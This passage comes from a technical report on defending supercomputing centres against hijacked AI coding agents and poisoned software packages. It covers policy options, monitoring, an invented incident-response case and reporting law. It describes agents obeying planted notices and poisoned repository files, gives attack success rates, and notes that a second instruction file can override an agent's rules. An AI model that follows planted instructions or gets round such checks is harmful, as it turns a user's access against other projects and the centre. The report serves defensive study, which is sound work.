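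The closest test with a live model comes from a company that sells a security system for agents. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, gave a small physics simulation to 16 agents, all running the same 8-billion-parameter model. Two of them found a false notice in the site notes telling them to run a much larger job and another that would archive the home directory. In the final run, one of the two obeyed. Two agents are too few to estimate how often agents would obey such a notice, and the model was far smaller than those behind commercial coding agents.

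Tests of commercial agents outside supercomputing give a rough idea of how often attacks might succeed on a cluster. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a user asks an agent to set up a project whose configuration file contains an attack. The attack worked in 25% of trials with Codex running GPT-5.5 and 5.6% with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. When the request was vague and full of typos, the rates rose to 32.5% and 14.3%. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports attack success rates of 23.3% for Codex and 16.7% for Claude Code, both with slightly older models. *Trojan Horse* (2026) used automatically built poisoned code repositories, which still often succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models.

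There is also some encouraging evidence. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studied attacks delivered through the logs that security teams analyse, found that current commercial models largely resist direct instructions. Real attacks also seem rare where researchers have looked. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, code submissions and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub for text that a web page hides but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, and four more in over two million README files. When they replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none. Their search would have missed instructions in plain view.

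A researcher who downloads popular code is therefore unlikely to encounter an attack by chance. An attacker who uses the same centre and knows which logs an agent will read is a more serious threat. Nobody has published a measurement of how often such an attack would succeed.

### Choosing a policy

The table applies five possible policies to the poisoned log.

| Policy | Effect on the attack | What it leaves open | Main cost |
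|---|---|---|---|
| Ban agents that act without approval | Stops it if users follow the ban and check each command | Agents that the centre doesn't recognise | Lost convenience; enforcement |
| Treat agents as ordinary users | None | Everything the user's account can do | Almost nothing at first |
| Separate agent account for each project | The kernel refuses access to project B | Damage inside project A | More accounts; awkward file ownership |
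| Credentials limited to one task | Blocks it if the limits exclude project B and unrelated jobs | Harm within the limits | Someone has to define each task |
| Approved extensions only | None | Logs, downloads and shared files | Staff time for reviews |

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits agents from acting repeatedly toward a goal unless a human approves each action. Researchers may still use an agent if they review and approve what it does, but safeguards written only into a prompt don't count as oversight. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, has a narrower rule. Its *Agentic Coding Best Practices* bars agents from the login servers for its Slurm cluster, where a script kills them.

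Zheng and colleagues argue that banning agents would give up their benefits and be hard to enforce, because agents use the same shell, files and scheduler as people. The enforcement argument is only partly convincing, because their own method recognised common agents by their processes. A centre could do the same, although it would miss agents that run on laptops. Harvard's agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, so requiring approval for every command would mean about 210 approvals an hour. NERSC warns that people who have to approve so many routine actions stop paying attention.

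Many centres treat agents much like ordinary users. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds users responsible for everything an agent does, as if they had typed the commands themselves, and FASRC has a similar policy for the cluster in the Harvard study. Zheng and colleagues object that this approach lets the risks grow as more people adopt agents. Holding users responsible may make them more careful, but it doesn't stop an agent from running a harmful command.

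In *AI Agents on HPC*, its guide for a Finnish university's Triton cluster, Aalto Scientific Computing directs people with coding tools to a separate login server and asks them to tell staff which agents they use. It has not officially approved any agent. It also provides rules that users can paste into an agent's instructions, such as never reading credentials, never running the version-control program git, and asking before submitting jobs, deleting files or changing permissions.

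Written rules work only if the model follows them. Slides from HTC26 (2026), a computing meeting in Wisconsin, illustrate how a user could easily undermine them by adding, in a subfolder, a second instruction file that tells the agent to ignore the first. The University of Southern California's research computing centre (USC CARC) therefore backs up its written rules with a program that checks each shell command and file action before the agent carries it out. The program can block a destructive command aimed at another group's directory even if the file permissions would allow it. But USC CARC acknowledges that users can install their own copy of an agent, and says a firm boundary also needs controls on the network and credentials.

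A separate agent account would make the kernel enforce part of that boundary. If the researcher's agent ran under an account that belonged only to project A, the planted instructions could not give it access to project B or her home directory. Staff could also tell from the logs which actions were the agent's. They would have to create an account for each user on each project, link it to a responsible person, and set group permissions so that the researcher could edit the agent's files. One shared account for everybody's agents would be much worse, since it would need access to every project and its compromise would be as dangerous as that of the service account in the Hugging Face intrusion.

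Sandboxes are easier to introduce but often protect less than users expect. NERSC recommends a mode that lets an agent write only inside its working directory, but the agent can still read everything its user can, including project B. Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* warns that containers on its clusters mount the user's home and scratch directories with write access, and that agents' built-in sandboxes are often unavailable on login nodes.

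Centres can give agents credentials that allow less than a full user account. In a survey of existing systems, Metere lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory's tokens, which work only for one project, and LARA-HPC, a system on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer that gives agents no shell and submits only jobs based on fixed templates. Metere's own system checks every job an agent tries to launch against a list of permitted programs and job sizes. Over five test runs, it refused all 24 launches that the planted instructions called for and allowed all 108 others. It doesn't check a job's input, so a hijacked agent could still run a permitted program on the wrong data.

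Tightly limiting what agents can do may only slightly reduce the work they complete. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) divided software repairs among agents with different rights, so that the agent that ran the tests and read the planted instructions couldn't change the source code. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 without restrictions. When all the agents shared one list of permitted actions, they also completed 68 repairs, but attacks still succeeded in 33 of 75 runs. Limits are easier to write for a repair than for research, where the user may not know in advance which files she will need. A centre could start with routine tasks such as diagnosing failed jobs, which seldom require access to more than one project.

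Extensions, which add instructions or code to an agent, need their own rule. Harvard found that 16.3% of agent users ran skills, plugins, tool servers or hooks. These have the user's full access, just as a compromised package does. Aalto Scientific Computing advises users to treat each skill as a program from a stranger, even though many are just text files and can look harmless. Users should read the whole skill first, and shouldn't install it if it asks for passwords or keys, lets the agent act with fewer approvals, or sends the project's data to outsiders. Few people will do this for every update, so a centre could review a small set of useful extensions itself and publish them read-only, as it does with datasets and models.

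## Detecting a compromise and recovering from it

None of the controls described so far stops every attack, so an intruder will sometimes get past all of them. Staff then have to detect the intrusion, work out how far it reached, and decide which machines, accounts and files they can still trust.

### Why attacks blend in

In a supercomputing centre, an unfamiliar program that downloads a terabyte overnight and keeps a processor fully busy is probably a training run, though it would look suspicious on an office network. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025 draft, finalised in 2026) warns that the volume of traffic into and out of a centre can overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools. It suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic so that the original isn't delayed.

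Monitoring programs on compute nodes can slow a training job by far more than the processor time they use. If a monitor interrupts training for 10 milliseconds every second, and each training step takes 100 milliseconds, it delays one step in ten and slows a single-node job by about 1%. On 64 nodes interrupted at random moments, the chance that at least one node is late in any given step is 1 − 0.9<sup>64</sup>, or 99.9%. All the others wait for it, so the job slows by nearly 10%. Running the monitor on a spare core, or on every node at the same instant, avoids most of this delay.

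NIST advises centres to log the management zone in most detail, then the access zone, and to give computing and storage the lowest priority. That order makes sense for protecting the scheduler, but a malicious package leaves most of its traces on compute nodes and in storage, where centres following this advice keep the fewest records. Many compute nodes also have no disk, so any logs they haven't sent elsewhere are lost at the next restart.

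### What each signal can show

CSCS relies heavily on its outbound firewall, which flags suspicious traffic and can block the source. The centre also aims to be able to cut off a single node or job quickly. Schuppli and colleagues don't report how many attacks the firewall has caught or how often it raises false alarms.

Malicious code inside a job can't switch off a firewall of this kind. The firewall can detect contact with a known bad address or an unusually large transfer. It usually can't show what an encrypted connection carried, and a stolen login key is far too small to trip a volume limit. It records a machine's address, not a user's name. Staff can match a compute node to a job through Slurm's records, but a connection from a login node could belong to any of dozens of people.

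Scheduler records list who ran what, when and on which nodes. They are least reliable for identifying what ran, because users choose their own job names and every Python job runs the same interpreter. Sudden changes in an account's habits are more informative, though coding agents now cause them too. Zheng and colleagues found that agents cancel jobs at 4.4 times the human rate.

Scheduler records are more useful when compared with other measurements. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) compared nodes' power draw with Slurm's records and detected a load that the researchers had created on a node with no job to test fault detection. This check would miss an intruder who submits jobs through a stolen account, because those jobs would have matching records.

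Lustre can log which files jobs create, change or delete. Centres seldom log every read because there are so many, so they can often tell which files a stolen account changed but not which it copied. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) rates eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the Linux kernel, as the most promising way to record such events. Its tests used one 24-core machine, so they don't establish how much overhead eBPF would add to a job on hundreds of nodes.

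Package inventories show which environments contain a bad version, but not whether anyone used it. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that helps staff find this out. It loads a small library into each new process and records the job number, the program and the files mapped into memory. Staff can use these records to work out which Python packages the process imported. Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs with the tool on LUMI, a supercomputer hosted in Finland.

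SIREN doesn't record processes inside containers, where much AI work runs. It would probably also miss packages written entirely in Python, because Python maps only compiled files into memory. An environment variable activates SIREN, so malicious code could turn it off for later processes.

### Classifying jobs from telemetry

Operators have long wanted to recognise a program from its effect on the hardware, partly to catch people mining cryptocurrency. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) put one power sensor on a rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran 12 scientific test programs. For some programs, up to 97% of the method's identifications were correct, and it found 95% of the runs. The method did less well when several programs shared the rack, and nobody in the test tried to disguise a program.

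GPUs report more detail. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine standard counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. On undisguised work, their classifier separated training from everything else, including mining, with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training and missed 1.1% of the training. Reading the counters added no measurable overhead, whereas the detailed profiling used in another study makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long.

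A centre could use such a classifier to find jobs in a training project that don't behave like training. The list would include cryptocurrency mining, but also a lot of legitimate data preparation and model testing. The classifier wouldn't flag an intruder who used a stolen account to train a model.

Detectors built specifically for mining can be much less accurate. The detector in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) caught 80% of mining samples but also flagged 20% of legitimate GPU-heavy programs. If 5 of a centre's 5,000 weekly GPU jobs were mining, a detector with those rates would raise about 1,000 alarms a week, of which four would be real.

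GPU telemetry is much better at revealing stolen computing time than stolen data. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) ran several simulated attacks on one GPU. The simulated cryptocurrency miner stood out because the GPU drew high power and ran at maximum clock speed while reporting no utilisation. Simulated data theft drew less power than an idle GPU and moved only about 600 kilobytes a second. Malware that steals login keys doesn't need to use the GPU.

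Another approach examines the program file. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, classified applications using hashes that stay similar when a file changes slightly. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.90 on 5,333 program files from 92 applications. None of the files were malicious, and the method reveals little about a Python job, because its program file is just the interpreter.

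Few centres seem to rely on any of this yet. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) found that none of the German centres it studied used machine learning to classify jobs in production, and many looked for problem jobs by hand. Lack of data isn't always the obstacle, since monitoring on the US supercomputer Perlmutter provides a time series for each GPU in every job (*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, 2025).

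### Tracing a malicious package: an invented case

In practice, the first sign of a compromise may well be a public warning. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

At 9:00 on a Monday, attackers publish a malicious version of a data-loading library. It runs whenever Python starts in an environment that contains it, and sends any keys it finds to a web address. A security company reports it at 9:00 that Thursday. The centre has no waiting period for new releases, but it keeps good records.

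The package inventory lists the version in 34 environments. The download log shows six more, which their owners have since updated or deleted. Of these 40 environments, 37 belong to one person each and three are shared by 23 other people, so 60 accounts are exposed.

**Jobs.** Those accounts have run 900 jobs since Monday morning. Process records connect 410 of them to the affected environments. Staff can't dismiss the other 490, because someone with a stolen key could have submitted jobs that never loaded the library. Six of those 490 followed a login from an unfamiliar address, and the account's owner says she didn't submit them, so an intruder has had access to the system.

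The accounts held 85 credentials: 48 login keys, 24 tokens for model hubs and code-hosting sites, and 13 keys for commercial clouds. The centre can block the login keys on its own machines, but it can't revoke the 37 tokens and cloud keys.

**Checkpoints and models.** Fourteen training runs loaded the library and wrote 130 checkpoints and nine finished models. A matching hash doesn't prove that any of these files is safe, because the library could have changed the numbers before the job computed the hash. The exposed accounts could also write to 700 older checkpoints. Of these, 638 match their recorded hashes, two don't, and 60 have no recorded hash. One finished model is in service at the centre and two are on a public hub. Another project has fine-tuned one of the nine, which brings the number of suspect models to ten.

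### What to do first

1. **Cut outbound access.** An affected job has started about every ten minutes since Monday, and each one can send out more keys. Staff block the reported address, then all outbound traffic from the 210 compute nodes and two login nodes involved, in case the malware has a second address. This doesn't keep out someone who already has a key, so they also suspend the 60 accounts and hold their queued jobs. Honest users lose access too, and jobs that need the internet will stall.

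2. **Preserve logs.** Staff copy the firewall, login, scheduler and process records to a machine that none of these accounts can reach. They also save temporary files and running processes' details from a sample of nodes. This has to happen before anyone restarts a node, since a restart would erase much of the evidence. Meanwhile, users should start revoking their outside tokens from a clean computer. Intruders can start testing stolen credentials within hours, and these have been exposed for up to three days.

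3. **Revoke keys.** The centre removes the old login keys and deletes the affected environments before it issues new ones. Otherwise the next Python program could steal the replacements. Staff also search the 60 home directories for startup files and login keys that the intruder may have added. Home directories are on shared storage, so rebuilding the nodes won't remove them.

4. **Rebuild nodes.** Staff restart all 212 machines from a clean system image, much as Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised nodes. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 70 node-hours. If the logs suggest that the intruder became root, staff also have to replace the MUNGE key on every node in the cluster and check the firmware, because Guo and Tomlinson warn that firmware implants survive reinstallation of the operating system. Doing this before revoking the keys would let the intruder log straight back in to a clean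 machine.

5. **Restore, retrain or withdraw.** The two altered checkpoints can come back from write-once copies. Each training run returns to its last checkpoint from before it loaded the library. The largest run, on 256 GPUs, switched to the bad version at 9:00 on Tuesday, so it has to repeat 48 hours of work, or 12,288 GPU-hours. The centre puts the previous version of its served model back into service, and the owners withdraw the two public ones and warn people who downloaded them.

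A group may ask to keep its suspect checkpoints, especially if analysts find that the library only stole keys. Keeping them may be a reasonable risk for an exploratory model that nobody else will use, as long as the model's record mentions the incident. It would be a poor choice for a model that will advise doctors, or for any file that the hijacked account could change.

### Why a model can't be cleaned like a node

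Staff can restore a compromised node without knowing what the intruder did to it, because they have a trusted copy of everything that belongs on its disk. A newly trained model has no such copy, since its weights came from the run under suspicion and nobody knows what they would have been otherwise. Scanners can miss a backdoor and further training may not remove it, so the only safe starting point is a checkpoint from before the compromise.

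Adapters, merged models and quantised copies made from a suspect model may inherit any backdoor it contains, and so may models trained on its answers. The centre can't withdraw them all unless it knows which models came from which.

### Records to keep before an incident

| Question | Record | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which environments had the bad version? | Dated inventories and download logs | Staff miss the six that users updated or deleted |
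| Which jobs loaded it? | Process records with job numbers | All 900 jobs are equally suspect |
| Where did data go? | Firewall and DNS logs | Staff can't tell which nodes contacted the attacker |
| Which keys were exposed? | A register of keys and outside tokens | Users have to remember what they stored |
| Which older files changed? | Hashes that users can't edit | All 700 older checkpoints are in doubt |
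| Which models are affected? | Links from data and code to checkpoints, models and copies | Withdrawn models live on in their descendants |

Guo and Tomlinson want operators to trace data from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights, and acknowledge that this is hard to do without slowing the computing. Recording which files went into a run is much easier than measuring how each affected the result, and it is enough for this case. The centre should keep the records for months, since an attack may go unnoticed for far longer than three days.

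### Who has to act

The operator can cut network access, suspend accounts and rebuild nodes. The project has to revoke its tokens for outside services and decide which work to repeat. Only a model's owner can withdraw it from a public hub, and the owner may be a company with no account at the centre. If the weights are encrypted with the owner's key, the operator can't check them.

These parties will sometimes disagree. A project with a deadline may want its nodes back before staff have copied the evidence. The user agreement should therefore let the operator suspend accounts, preserve evidence and stop a served model without asking first. It can let the model's owner decide whether to release it again, provided the operator may still refuse to host it. Centres will have to write much of this themselves, because NIST's 2025 draft added nothing supercomputer-specific to the general catalogue's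 incident-response controls.

### Reporting duties in the EU and the US

Which duties apply depends on the organisation and on the data involved. These are the deadlines most likely to matter:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The institution that decides how the personal data are used | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
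| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Organisations covered by national law | For a significant incident, a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Hospitals, insurers and similar bodies | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery, for patients |
| US federal incident guidelines | Federal agencies, to CISA | One hour after the agency's security team identifies the incident |
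| US defence contracts | Contractors that hold protected defence information | 72 hours after discovery |

Under GDPR, a centre that only processes a hospital's data must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay. The hospital must report it to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, including weekends. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches. Centres should plan for 72 hours unless that change has taken effect.

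NIS2 covers some research organisations and lets each country decide whether to include universities. It may also cover a centre as a provider of cloud or data-centre services. The EU's AI Act also requires serious incidents to be reported, but it exempts models built and used only for scientific research.

The US has no single equivalent. States have their own breach laws, and a grant or data-use agreement may set a shorter deadline than any statute. A 2022 federal law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours once CISA's final rule takes effect. The rule CISA proposed in 2024 would cover many universities. CISA postponed the final rule to May 2026, so a US centre should check whether the duty now applies to it.
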